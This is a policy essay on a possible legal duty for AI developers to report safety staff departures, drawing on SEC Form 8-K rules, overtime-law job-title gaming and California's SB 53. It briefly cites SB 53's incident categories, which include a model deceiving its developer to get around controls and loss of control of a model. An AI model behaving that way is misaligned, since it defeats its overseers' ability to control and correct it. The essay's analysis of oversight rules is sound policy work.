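# How AI developers could avoid a duty to report safety staff departures, and what such a duty might discourage

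## What a duty to report safety departures would require

An exit-disclosure duty legally requires a company to file a notice when a specified person leaves. United States securities law already requires listed companies to do this when a director or top executive leaves. Some people who want outsiders to know more about artificial intelligence (AI) developers would extend the duty to safety staff, meaning the people who test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards or advise on whether a model is fit to release. Legislators could require companies to send the notice to a regulator or post it on a public register.

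The case for such a duty starts from what employees know. Safety staff work with unreleased models, see the tests that went badly, and hear the arguments before a launch. Outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish and what the law requires it to report. Confidentiality terms or career worries may keep employees from sharing what they know, but other people can observe a resignation even when the person leaving says nothing.

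Resigning also means giving something up, which makes it more credible than a complaint that involves no sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit over safety, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. The reasons for most departures are much less clear. People leave for better offers, for family reasons or because they are tired, and someone who does leave over safety may have misjudged facts that colleagues weighed differently. A duty to report would also add little in a case like Coxon's, where the person made their reasons public, so it would be useful mainly when people leave without publicly explaining why.

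AI developers currently have no duty to report safety staff departures. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have introduced a bill that would create one, though a new Congress sits from January 2027. The main laws on advanced AI require reports about what models do, and even a head of safety's resignation on the day of a launch would not trigger one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes these laws for laboratory staff. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of total computing work. They must report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the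 state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they have found in their internal use of models. The European Union's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will allow 72 hours.

The same laws do protect staff who speak up. Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or managing risk may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with evidence of a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate. But the employees have to come forward themselves, and they are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is such a danger or that the company has broken the law. A researcher who only thinks the company is moving too fast has no protected report to make. An exit-disclosure duty would require the company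 to report the departure without waiting for the employee to come forward.

European regulators might also find the information useful. Kodama and Chen note that signatories to the Code of Practice must give their risk management teams appropriate resources and keep those staff independent. A record of who had left would help anyone checking whether a company had done so, but the provisions Kodama and Chen describe don't require companies to supply one.

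### The nearest existing rule

The closest model is Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form that companies with publicly traded shares use to report important events to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between quarterly and annual reports. The company must normally file within four business days of the event.

Item 5.02 treats directors and officers differently. When a director resigns, retires, declines to stand again or loses the seat, the company must report the fact and the date. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of it, the company must also briefly describe the circumstances, and the director may add a letter in reply. Companies rarely report such disagreements.

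The officers covered by the item are the principal executive officer, the president, the principal financial, accounting and operating officers, and anyone who performs similar functions. It also covers the "named executive officers", a group that SEC rules identify mainly by pay. When one of these people leaves the post, the company must report the departure and its date but need not give a reason. So if a finance chief with no board seat quit in protest over safety, the notice could give only a name, a title and a date.

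SEC staff guidance limits what an outsider would see. The SEC's *Current Report on Form 8-K Frequently Asked Questions* (2004) allows a company to disclose most reportable events in a quarterly or annual report instead of a separate Form 8-K, if the event falls within the four business days before that report, so a departure could appear deep in a long document. Under the same guidance, a company reports changes in directors and principal officers only for the parent company, whereas many other items on the form also cover subsidiaries. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, for example, so Alphabet would have to file a Form 8-K when one of DeepMind's research heads left only if that person also counted as a director or covered officer of Alphabet.

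When the SEC created Form 8-K in 1936, a company could wait 40 days to report an event that happened on the first of the month. By 2002, according to the SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2002), the form had nine items, with deadlines of five business days or 15 calendar days. One item covered directors who resigned over disagreements. The SEC proposed to extend it to directors who left for other reasons and to principal officers, and to cut the deadline to two business days. It presumed that such events were important enough to investors to need prompt disclosure, and argued that faster reporting would leave less room for deception. The final version, which took effect in August 2004, kept the wider coverage but set the deadline at four business days.

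A trigger is the set of conditions that makes a filing compulsory. A reason-based trigger applies only if the person left for a specified kind of reason, such as a disagreement. A reason-neutral trigger applies to every departure of a covered person, meaning anyone whose departure can set off the duty. The SEC started with a reason-based trigger and added a reason-neutral one. Today a company must file whenever a director leaves, and a disagreement affects only how much it has to disclose.

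### Anthropic as a listed company

The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a listed company on November 19, 2026. Item 5.02 therefore applies to it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board. In *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*, Rao (2026) reported trades in the company's shares as its chief financial officer and did not tick the box for directors. All three hold posts that Item 5.02 lists. If either Amodei left the board over a disagreement, the company would have to describe it, but if Krishna Rao left over the same disagreement, the company would only have to report the date.

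Further down the company hierarchy, the answer depends on who counts as an executive officer. SEC rules include the president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. The named executive officers are a smaller group, usually made up of the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid executive officers after them. Item 5.02 identifies them from the company's latest filing that had to disclose executive pay, which for a newly listed company is the prospectus. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reported pay figures from the prospectus for both Amodeis and for Rao.

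Item 5.02 covers only about a dozen people at Anthropic, or 0.4 percent of the staff. They are the seven directors, the chief financial officer, two more named executive officers, and separate heads of accounting and operations if the company has them. The number of directors and the staff total of around 3,000 come from Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart last updated in May 2026.

Item 5.02 of Form 8-K does not cover an ordinary researcher, however important the work. Even a researcher who earned more than the finance chief would not be an executive officer. The item would cover a head of safety only if that person either held a board seat or both made policy for the company and ranked among its best-paid executives. Anthropic could still choose to announce a researcher's exit under the form's optional item for other events that a company thinks its shareholders should know about.

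The director rule has some bearing on safety at Anthropic because of the company's unusual structure. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and are meant to bring expertise in AI safety and other fields. The Trust can generally elect and remove a class of directors who will make up a majority of the board. If one of those directors resigned over a safety decision, and an executive officer knew that was the reason, the company would have to describe the dispute within four business days. Being a trustee does not make someone a director or officer, so a trustee's departure would not trigger Item 5.02.

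The form has these limits because it exists to inform investors. Advocates of an exit-disclosure duty for AI developers would need a new rule, because they have a different audience in mind and want to hear about employees whom investors may never have heard of.

### A simple draft rule

Someone writing that rule for the first time might produce something like this:

> If a safety employee resigns because of a disagreement over safety, the developer must report the resignation and the reason for it within ten days.

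The sentence is invented, but it is a natural first attempt. It applies the part of Item 5.02 on directors' disagreements to employees, but omits the part that requires companies to report departures whatever the reason. A company would therefore not have to file anything when an employee leaves without a disagreement. The director rule was similar in this respect before 2004.

The draft rule can be tested on a hypothetical company that develops advanced AI models and has 2,000 staff, 60 of whom work in safety. In a typical year, nine of the 60 leave, two over safety concerns and seven for the usual mix of other reasons. If everyone applied the rule honestly, the company would file two notices a year.

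A drafter would want to include the reason for leaving. On these numbers, an outsider who learns only that a member of the safety staff has left should put the chance that safety was the cause at two in nine, or about 22 percent. Trouble also takes longer to show up in a count of all departures. Suppose four more people than usual leave over safety one year, raising the total from nine to 13. If departures happen independently of one another, a total of 13 or more will occur by chance about one year in eight, so an outsider could conclude little from it. But the same four people raise the number leaving over safety from two to six, and six or more will occur by chance only about one year in 60. Counting by reason therefore makes a rise in safety departures much easier to detect, provided that somebody sorts the departures correctly. Reporting only the safety departures also spares the other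 seven people a public notice about a decision that may have involved illness or family.

That proviso is the weakness in the draft rule, because it lets the company decide which departures are reportable, and the company has the most to lose from a filing. With only two reportable departures a year, a company that leaves one out withholds half of the information.

### Gaming, evasion and chilling effects

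Companies could respond to the duty in ways that damage it without all being misconduct, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

A company games the duty when it stays within the wording but arranges facts or labels so that the duty does not apply, or applies without harming the company. Suppose a company changes a safety evaluator's title to "model quality engineer" in March but leaves her work the same. In June she resigns because managers overruled her on a test result. The company files no report, on the ground that she was not a safety employee.

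Evasion means failing to file a report when the duty applies. For example, a researcher with "safety" in his title emails his manager that he is resigning because the company launched a model before his team had finished testing it. The manager archives the email, and the company files no report within the ten days allowed.

A reporting duty has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing something useful. For example, a hiring manager might have two good candidates for the safety team, one of whom has publicly criticized the industry's testing. The manager picks the other because the company might have to file a notice if the critic later left. The company has broken no rule and has no departure to report, but its safety team is missing a critic it would otherwise have had.

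Evasion, gaming and chilling effects need different remedies. Inspections and fines can deter evasion because there is a breach to find. They do little against gaming, where the company has complied with the wording of the duty, so the wording itself has to be improved. Neither enforcement nor better wording directly addresses a chilling effect, and both could make it worse, because the harder it is to avoid a filing, the more reason a company has to avoid employing someone whose departure might require one.

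The distinction between gaming and evasion is less clear than the examples suggest. The draft rule does not define "safety employee", so a court might hold that the retitled evaluator was still one because of the work she did, and that the company's failure to report in June was a breach. Companies also reorganize for ordinary reasons, and an outsider looking at a single case often can't tell whether a new title three months before a resignation was meant to avoid the duty.

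### How each strategy uses the wording

No AI developer has yet operated under a duty like this, so any account of how one would respond is a prediction. The draft rule's wording is still a fair guide to where developers would try to avoid it. The table covers the rule phrase by phrase.

| Words in the draft rule | What the company could do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "A developer" | Employ safety staff through an affiliate or a contractor | The person leaves a firm that develops no models |
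| "within ten days" | Count from the last day on the payroll, after months of paid leave | The notice arrives long after the person stopped work |
| "the resignation" | Dismiss the person, agree on a redundancy or let a fixed-term contract run out | The person has left without resigning |
| "any safety employee" | Change the title, or move the person to a product team before the exit | The person who leaves is not on the safety staff |
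| "because of a disagreement over safety" | Record some other reason, perhaps in a separation agreement | The company treats the exit as personal |
| "and state the reason" | File a short account in its own words before the leaver has spoken | A notice exists, and it plays down the dispute |

A separation agreement is a contract that sets the terms of a departure, often with payment in return for promises by the person leaving. A company can use one agreement to set the departure date, replace a resignation with an agreed exit and record a bland reason that both sides have signed.

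A company can make some of these moves without a false statement. For example, a researcher might lose an argument about a launch, start answering recruiters' messages and accept a better-paid job elsewhere. She leaves because of both the disagreement and the money, and the company can truthfully record the money as a reason. The draft rule does not specify whether the disagreement has to be the only cause, the main cause or one cause among several, so the company has an incentive to choose the narrowest reading.

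Requiring several conditions together also favors the company. A filing is due only if the person was a safety employee, resigned, and did so because of a disagreement over safety, so the company can avoid filing by making just one of these conditions fail. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 30 percent chance of doing this for each condition, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all three conditions hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The invented company, which ought to file two notices a year, would file an average of 0.7, and an outsider who saw none for a whole year could conclude very little. Dropping one condition would raise the average to about one a year, but it would also extend the duty to people the drafter meant to leave out.

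In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the company does file a report, but it controls the characterization, meaning its account of why and how the person left. "Left to pursue independent research after a difference of views on priorities" would arguably state a reason, and few outsiders would guess that the difference concerned a dangerous test result. The draft rule does not require the company to show the account to the person who left or to file that person's reply. If that person has signed a confidentiality agreement, the company's account may be the only one the public sees.

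Hiring fewer likely dissenters would reduce the number of people who might later meet the conditions for a report, whatever those conditions are. This tactic is not in the table because it doesn't exploit any particular phrase. Managers could also reduce the number of reportable departures, less visibly, by discouraging staff from putting disagreements in writing, so that a later resignation has no documented cause. A drafter who closed every gap in the table would still have to address both tactics.

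## Who counts as safety staff: job titles and actual duties

The draft rule applies when "a safety employee" resigns, but it lets the company decide who that is. A legislator could instead define the group by title, function or access. A definition by title covers people whose job title or team name marks them as safety staff. A definition by function covers people who do certain work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, whatever their title. A definition by access covers people who can see certain information, such as test results for unreleased models, even if they don't work on safety.

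Titles are the easiest of these to check, because a regulator needs only an organization chart, but they are also the easiest to change. Suppose the invented company moves 20 of its 60 safety staff to a new "product quality" department without changing their work. If those 20 are as likely to resign over safety as the other 40, the expected number of filings falls by a third, from two a year to about 1.3, and the chance of a year with no filings rises from about one in seven to about one in four. The company could reduce filings further by moving its most outspoken critics. If the 20 included critics who accounted for three-quarters of the resignations over safety, it would file only about once every two years.

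A definition based on job titles would also miss some safety staff at companies that aren't trying to avoid the duty. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, and Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, are senior safety researchers at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.) Neither title contains the word "safety". A legislator could add "alignment" and "oversight" to a list of words, but a company can easily invent a team name that isn't on the list.

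Defining safety staff by what they can access comes closest to what outsiders want, which is to know when people with inside knowledge leave. Companies that log who opens which files would also have a record for a regulator to inspect. But many employees have access. If 500 of the invented company's 2,000 staff could open the test results and left at the same rate as the safety staff, 75 of them would leave each year. Even if three of the 75 left over safety, an outsider who saw one of these departures should assume only a 4 percent chance that safety was the cause.

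The company could also shrink the covered group by letting fewer people see the results, which would make the company less safe. California's SB 53, by contrast, encourages developers to share some safety information with staff. The legal research group LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a developer has reason to tell staff that it has reported an imminent danger, because otherwise they may report it themselves.

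### Evidence from overtime law

A test based on actual duties seems like the natural answer to retitling, and American overtime law has used one for decades. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay at least one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week, unless the employee is exempt. Between 2010 and 2018, employers in most states could treat a manager as exempt only if the manager earned a fixed salary of at least $455 a week and did mainly executive, administrative or professional work. Under the eCFR regulation *Job titles insufficient*, a title alone does not make anyone exempt.

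Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, investigated whether employers use titles to avoid paying overtime anyway. They used job advertisements that the data company Burning Glass Technologies had gathered from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. They kept 450,025 full-time jobs that paid within $50 of the threshold and left out five states with their own thresholds. They counted a title as managerial if it contained a word such as "manager", "supervisor", "coordinator" or "lead".

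Among advertised jobs paying just below the threshold of $455 a week, 1.4 percent were salaried posts with managerial titles. Just above it, the share was 6.9 percent. Cohen and colleagues call this a 485 percent increase, but a rise from 1.4 to 6.9 percent is an increase of about 390 percent. In a stricter comparison, they included all jobs within $50 of the threshold and adjusted for differences in pay, education, experience, employer and year. They found an increase of 80 percent, close to the 89 percent in an earlier draft by Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2021).

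The jump appeared only where a managerial title could save the employer money. Cohen and colleagues found no jump at $405 or $505, among jobs paid by the hour or day, or at $455 in states with other thresholds. Some of the titles were hard to take seriously, such as "director of first impressions" for a front-desk job and "carpet shampoo manager". Salaried jobs with titles like these were more than twice as common just above the threshold as just below it.

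Part of the jump may come from lawful raises for real managers. An employer paying a real manager $440 a week could raise the salary by $15 and lawfully stop paying overtime. Such raises would also produce a cluster of managers just above the threshold, and they would help explain why the share of managerial jobs dips from 2.8 percent between $405 and $430 to 1.4 percent just before $455. The advertisements don't record what people did at work, so they can't show how much of the jump came from these raises. But raises for real managers would not explain the extra carpet shampoo managers. Cohen and colleagues also found that firms offering salaried managerial jobs just above the threshold were more likely to face Labor Department findings that they had broken the law.

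Cohen and colleagues considered a worker who earns exactly $455 a week, or $23,660 a year, and works the average 3.6 hours of weekly overtime. Giving that worker a managerial title saves the employer $3,194 a year in overtime pay, or 13.5 percent of the salary. They estimated national savings of about $4 billion a year, assuming that employers gave about 31 percent of the managerial titles above the threshold in order to avoid overtime. The Labor Department's enforcement produced $226 million in back wages in 2019, but that figure understates the risk to employers because it omits private lawsuits. In one of these, a court awarded $35 million to 1,424 Family Dollar "store managers" who spent most of their time stocking shelves, running cash registers and cleaning.

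So employers misused titles even though the law required them to look at duties. Cohen and colleagues explain that outsiders can usually verify pay but not duties, and that the title is often the only visible sign of what a job involves. Unless somebody checks the actual work, a test based on duties will in practice depend on titles.

That problem would also arise at AI developers, whose offices are at least as closed to outsiders as a discount store. But an employer saves a known sum on each mislabeled manager, whereas an AI developer would avoid an embarrassing notice that it might never have had to file, and nobody has measured how much developers would value avoiding it. Safety researchers are also better able than front desk staff to resist a misleading title, because they can find other jobs and many will want a title that reflects their field. Cohen and colleagues found less overtime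 avoidance where workers were better educated and more where employers had greater bargaining power. A regulator could also interview all 60 safety staff at one company, which is impossible with millions of low-paid managers.

An exit-disclosure duty would be harder to enforce in one respect, though. Wrongly classified store managers have a reason to sue because they are owed money, whereas a wrongly classified safety researcher loses nothing when the company fails to file a notice, and may welcome the privacy.

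### California's "covered employee"

SB 53 already contains a function test for safety staff, which a legislator might be tempted to copy. Its strongest whistleblower protections go to a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be any of the following:

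- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

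The definition does not depend on job titles, so moving an evaluator to "product quality" would not by itself exclude her. But LawAI describes both broad and narrow readings. A broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights can cause a loss of property and security staff address the risk of theft. A narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that the courts may have to decide.

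An exit-disclosure duty that used this definition would have the same uncertainty. Suppose the invented company also has 100 security staff, and only 15 of its 60 safety staff work on catastrophic risks. The broad reading would cover 160 people and the narrow one 15. If 15 percent of each group left in a year, as the safety staff do, the company would have 24 departures to consider under the broad reading and about two under the narrow one, which it could choose in good faith.

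Courts are also less likely to settle the question for an exit-disclosure duty than for SB 53. A fired whistleblower has a strong reason to argue for the broad reading in court, because their protection depends on it. When a company fails to report a departure, only the regulator has much reason to argue for it, and the regulator may never learn that the person left.

If the definition covers staff "responsible" for assessing a risk, a company could also avoid the duty by making one manager formally responsible and describing the 14 people who do the testing as support. A definition that covers anyone who "performs or contributes to" the work would prevent this.

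The definition also leaves out people who are not employees. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to the July 2025 analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and it gave some protection to outside organizations that helped a developer assess catastrophic risks. It also protected any employee who reported such a risk, whatever their job. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, and the committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes.

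In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the final law also excludes consultants, external auditors, and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. Luskin prefers the approach of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

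Leaving contractors out of an exit-disclosure duty would matter a great deal. LawAI reports that leading developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If the invented company hired its next ten testers through an agency, they could all quit over a launch without triggering a notice.

### The SEC's test for executive officers

The SEC's definition of an executive officer, Rule 3b-7, also depends partly on a person's duties, because it covers anyone who makes policy for the company. Under the rule's text, which FindLaw reproduces as *Definition of "executive officer"*, officers of a subsidiary can count if they make policy for the parent company.

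In practice, companies decide for themselves who meets the test for an executive officer. *How Many “Executive Officers” Should a Company Have?*, the law firm Perkins Coie's advice to in-house lawyers, emphasizes that the answer depends on actual duties rather than titles. It also describes how companies compare the length of their lists with those of their peers. A company may add people to match its competitors, but it also has reasons to keep the list short, because each extra officer brings more paperwork and financial websites report the trades of everyone on it. AI developers would have similar reasons to list few safety staff, and if a group of them all did so, none would look unusual compared with the others.

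The SEC tested how far the rule reaches when it sued Gary Prince of the listed company Integral Systems. From 1998 to 2006 Prince was the company's director of mergers and acquisitions and supervised its contracts department, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. He advised the chief executive closely and worked on press releases and financial statements, but the company's public filings did not list him as an officer. The SEC argued that he had been one in practice.

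The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, finding that Prince's duties "did not involve performing policy making functions". He had a lot of influence over acquisitions but not the final say. In May 2013 the court entered judgment for the SEC on one count and for Prince on all the others, according to NYU Law. The law firm Williams Mullen wrote in *Who are your Section 16 officers* that the SEC had given companies little guidance on what a policy-making function is.

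Most safety staff are in Prince's position. They test a model, write up what they find and advise against a release, but somebody else decides. A definition based on the power to decide would cover the executive who overruled the evaluators but not the evaluators. An exit-disclosure duty therefore needs to list the kinds of work it covers, including advice, and should apply whether or not the company follows that advice.

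### Jacob Coxon and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Two real cases help show the limits of each definition. The first is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. In the resignation statement, Coxon described three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

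The second case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, moving its remaining members to other research groups. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company the same week. OpenAI said the change would integrate the work more deeply into its research, while Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities. The case can be used to test the definitions whichever account is right.

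The table applies them to Coxon, to a hypothetical member of the Superalignment team who moved to another research group and resigned six months later, and to a contractor who tests models.

| Definition | Coxon | Former Superalignment researcher | Contract tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title contains "safety" | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Function test for safety work | Probably not covered | Covered if the work continued | Covered if the rule includes contractors |
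| Access to safety information | Depends on what Coxon could see | Depends on the new role | Covered if the rule includes contractors |
| SB 53 "covered employee" | Probably not covered | Covered on a broad reading if the work continued | Probably not covered |
| SEC "executive officer" | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A test based on job titles would have missed even the people who ran the Superalignment team. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and "Superalignment" does not contain the word "safety". A test based on current duties works better, but only while the person is still doing safety work. If the researcher in the table had moved to improving a chatbot's speed, the test would no longer cover them six months later, though they might still know more about the old team's unfinished work than anyone left at the company.

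Coxon's case is more awkward because the definitions a drafter would find most sensible all seem to miss the year's most widely noticed AI safety resignation. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But the filings would also omit a pretraining colleague who held the same views and left quietly.

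A drafter could respond by covering all research staff. This has some merit, since people outside safety teams also worry about safety. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But the main reason to report departures is that safety staff know about particular models and tests, whereas Coxon's statement was about the race between companies, which outsiders could already see. It seems reasonable to let the duty miss someone like Coxon, as long as nobody treats the filings as a count of everyone who leaves over safety.

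Another limit is that a function test would produce no notice when safety staff raise concerns but stay. Any reasonable test would cover Hubinger and Marks, who both publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

### Wording that is harder to avoid

A better definition would describe the work, reach back in time and require the company to identify people before it knows who will leave. It might read:

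> "Safety staff" means anyone who, under any title and any form of contract, regularly does or contributes to any of the following work: testing the developer's models for dangerous abilities or behavior; building or checking safeguards against them; or advising on, or deciding, whether a model is safe to train, use or release. A person remains safety staff for 12 months after last doing such work. Every three months the developer must give the regulator a list of its safety staff, and must show each person how it has classified them. The developer must report within ten days when a member of its safety staff moves to other work, and when it dissolves, merges or renames a team that includes safety staff.

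This wording is also invented. Its function test uses "regularly" because overtime law shows the problem with a test based on someone's main duty. A company could give an evaluator product work for three days a week and argue that safety had become a sideline. "Regularly" is vaguer than a fixed share of working hours, but a fixed share would be hard to check because engineers rarely keep timesheets, and a company could keep someone's safety work just below it. "Regularly" would still lead to some disputes over whether the test covers engineers who run a safety test every month or so.

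The 12-month look-back period covers anyone who did covered work at any time in the year before leaving. It matters most when someone's duties actually change. The evaluator whom the company retitled in March kept her old duties, so the function test alone covers her in June. If the company had given her different work in March, only the look-back period would cover her. To avoid a notice, the company would have to keep her for a year after moving her, which is difficult if she is angry enough to quit.

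A longer look-back period would catch more people, but the extra notices would be less useful. Suppose six of the invented company's safety staff move to other work each year, and 15 percent of them leave within a year of moving. A 12-month period would add about one notice a year to the usual nine, and a 24-month period would add nearly two. Someone who leaves after 23 months in marketing probably does so for reasons that have little to do with safety. Twelve months seems a fair compromise, though no experience with AI developers supports that exact number.

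The staff list addresses the weakness Cohen and colleagues identified, that outsiders cannot see what people do. Under the original draft, the company decides whether someone counted as a safety employee only after that person resigns, when it knows exactly how much damage a notice would do. With a list, it has to decide months earlier and for everyone at once. A list that shrinks from 60 names to 40 in one quarter would prompt questions even if nobody had left. The regulator could also compare the list with the names on published safety tests and with the company's job advertisements.

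A company could still file a short list of safety staff from the start, as some do with executive officers. Showing employees how they are classified helps, because they know what work they do, but they need a reason to object. Legislators could provide one by treating anyone on the list as a covered employee under SB 53, so that a researcher who was left off would gain whistleblower protection by being added. This would also give the company another reason to keep the list short, so the regulator would still need to check the list.

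If developers had to report reassignments, regulators would learn of cases like the Superalignment team when they happen. OpenAI would have had to report in May 2024 that it had dissolved the team and where its members had gone. The duty would not have required OpenAI to admit a motive or a regulator to prove one. Many such notices would describe ordinary reorganizations, but a regulator could still learn from them by checking a year later how many of the people who moved were still doing safety work. The rules on reporting hospital doctors are similar in that they apply regardless of what a hospital calls its action.

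### Objections to covering more people

Maintaining a list of 60 names and reporting the nine safety staff who leave in a typical year would be a small burden for a large developer, though companies would object to it. Classifying people with mixed duties and updating the list as projects change would be harder. Including agency staff would add to the work, because a developer may not know when a tester leaves the agency. The rule could avoid that problem by treating the end of the person's work for the developer as the departure.

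Privacy is a stronger objection. A public list of the people who test models for help with biological weapons would be useful to recruiters and foreign intelligence services, and it could expose staff to harassment. The regulator should therefore keep the list confidential. There is a precedent in SB 53, which exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from the state's public records law. The attorney general publishes only anonymized totals. Totals protect people less well when the numbers are small. If a company reported one departure from a team of four, anybody could probably use a professional networking site to work out who had left. Publishing figures for the whole company once a year would reduce that risk, but the information would be older and less specific.

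Broad coverage could also hide important departures among many unimportant ones. If the rule covers only the invented company's 60 safety staff, nine departures a year are normal, and four or more extra will occur by chance about one year in eight. If it also covers the 100 security staff, 24 departures are normal, and four or more extra will occur by chance nearly one year in four, so the same rise in safety departures becomes much easier to dismiss as chance. Recording each person's function on the list and in the notice would solve this, because readers could then count the evaluators separately from the security engineers.

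## What counts as leaving: timing, transfers and negotiated exits

Besides identifying safety staff, a rule has to define a departure event, meaning the change in someone's work that it treats as leaving. The draft rule uses resignation and gives the company ten days to report it. But the ten days could start with a conversation, a letter, a signature or the last day of pay. The draft also doesn't cover people who leave without resigning.

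### The dates a rule could use

Suppose an evaluator at the invented company tells her manager on March 2 that she is thinking of leaving. On March 16 she says she has decided to go. She signs a separation agreement on April 6 and stops work on April 10. The company launches a new model on April 15 and keeps her on the payroll until September 30.

| Event that starts the ten days | Date | Filing deadline | Who mostly controls the date |
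|---|---|---|---|
| She says she is thinking of leaving | March 2 | March 12 | The evaluator |
| She says she has decided to leave | March 16 | March 26 | The evaluator |
| She signs the agreement | April 6 | April 16 | Both sides |
| She stops work | April 10 | April 20 | Mostly the company |
| She leaves the payroll | September 30 | October 10 | The company |

The company would have to file before the launch only if the ten days ran from one of the two March dates. If they ran from the end of her pay, the company could launch the model in April, sell shares in June and report the departure in October, more than six months after she gave notice. It might have kept paying her for an unrelated reason, such as delaying her move to a competitor, so an outsider could infer little about its motives from the late report.

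Starting the duty at the first conversation about leaving would be a mistake, though. If 20 of the 60 safety staff talked to a manager about leaving in a given year and nine of them left, 11 of the 20 notices would concern people who stayed. Staff would also learn not to tell managers they were unhappy, at the point when the company could still do something about it.

Under the SEC's staff guidance on Item 5.02, a company must file once a director gives notice of a decision to resign, even if the notice is oral, conditional or not yet accepted. It need not file because a director is discussing or considering a resignation. The filing must also give the resignation's effective date. Whether a conversation was discussion or notice depends on the facts, and the SEC suggests that companies could require directors to send any notice straight to the corporate secretary.

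*Director Resignations* (Jenkins, 2025) describes a case in which whether a filing was late depended on the day a director's resignation took effect. A director of Klotho Neurosciences resigned by email on Sunday, August 25, 2024. On Monday the company asked him to confirm, and to say whether he would use a contractual right to name his successor, which he said he would not. The company filed its Form 8-K on Friday, August 30. That was the last permitted day if the four business days ran from Monday's exchange, but a day late if they ran from Sunday's email. SEC staff later questioned whether the company could use Form S-3, a shorter form for selling shares that is open only to companies that file on time. Klotho replied that the resignation had become final on Monday, once the "necessary corporate steps were complete", and the staff did not pursue the point.

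An AI developer could use the same argument to gain much more than a day. If a resignation counts only when certain steps are complete, the company can add steps, such as an exit interview, a handover plan or a human resources form. The ten days should therefore start when the person first tells any manager they are resigning, whether or not the company has accepted the resignation.

The SEC's treatment of conditional resignations needs some adjustment for safety staff. An evaluator who says "I'll resign if we launch on April 15" has arguably given conditional notice. Reporting it would warn a regulator before the launch, but it would also turn an argument with a manager into an official record, which might discourage the evaluator from objecting at all. It seems better for a reporting duty to ignore conditions that the company sets, such as finishing a handover, but to wait until any conditions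 the employee sets are met.

The company's filing can still come too late. If the evaluator had given notice on April 10, the company could have launched on April 15 and filed on April 20. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the company to file within ten days or before its next model release, whichever is sooner. The company would then have to file quickly if someone resigned the night before a launch, but a filing with a name and a few dates should not take long.

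### Leaving without resigning

The company could also take away the evaluator's work without ending her employment. For example, it could make her a "senior safety adviser" who keeps her salary, loses access to test results and attends one meeting every three months. The function test in the previous section might help the company, because it covers people who advise on whether a model is safe. The company could therefore say that she is still on the safety staff and has not moved to other work.

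SEC staff faced the same question about executives when a company gave a principal operating officer's duties to other people but let the officer keep the same job and title. The staff answered that the company had to report a termination because the person no longer functioned as the principal operating officer. An exit-disclosure duty could treat the adviser the same way by counting a large reduction in safety work as a departure.

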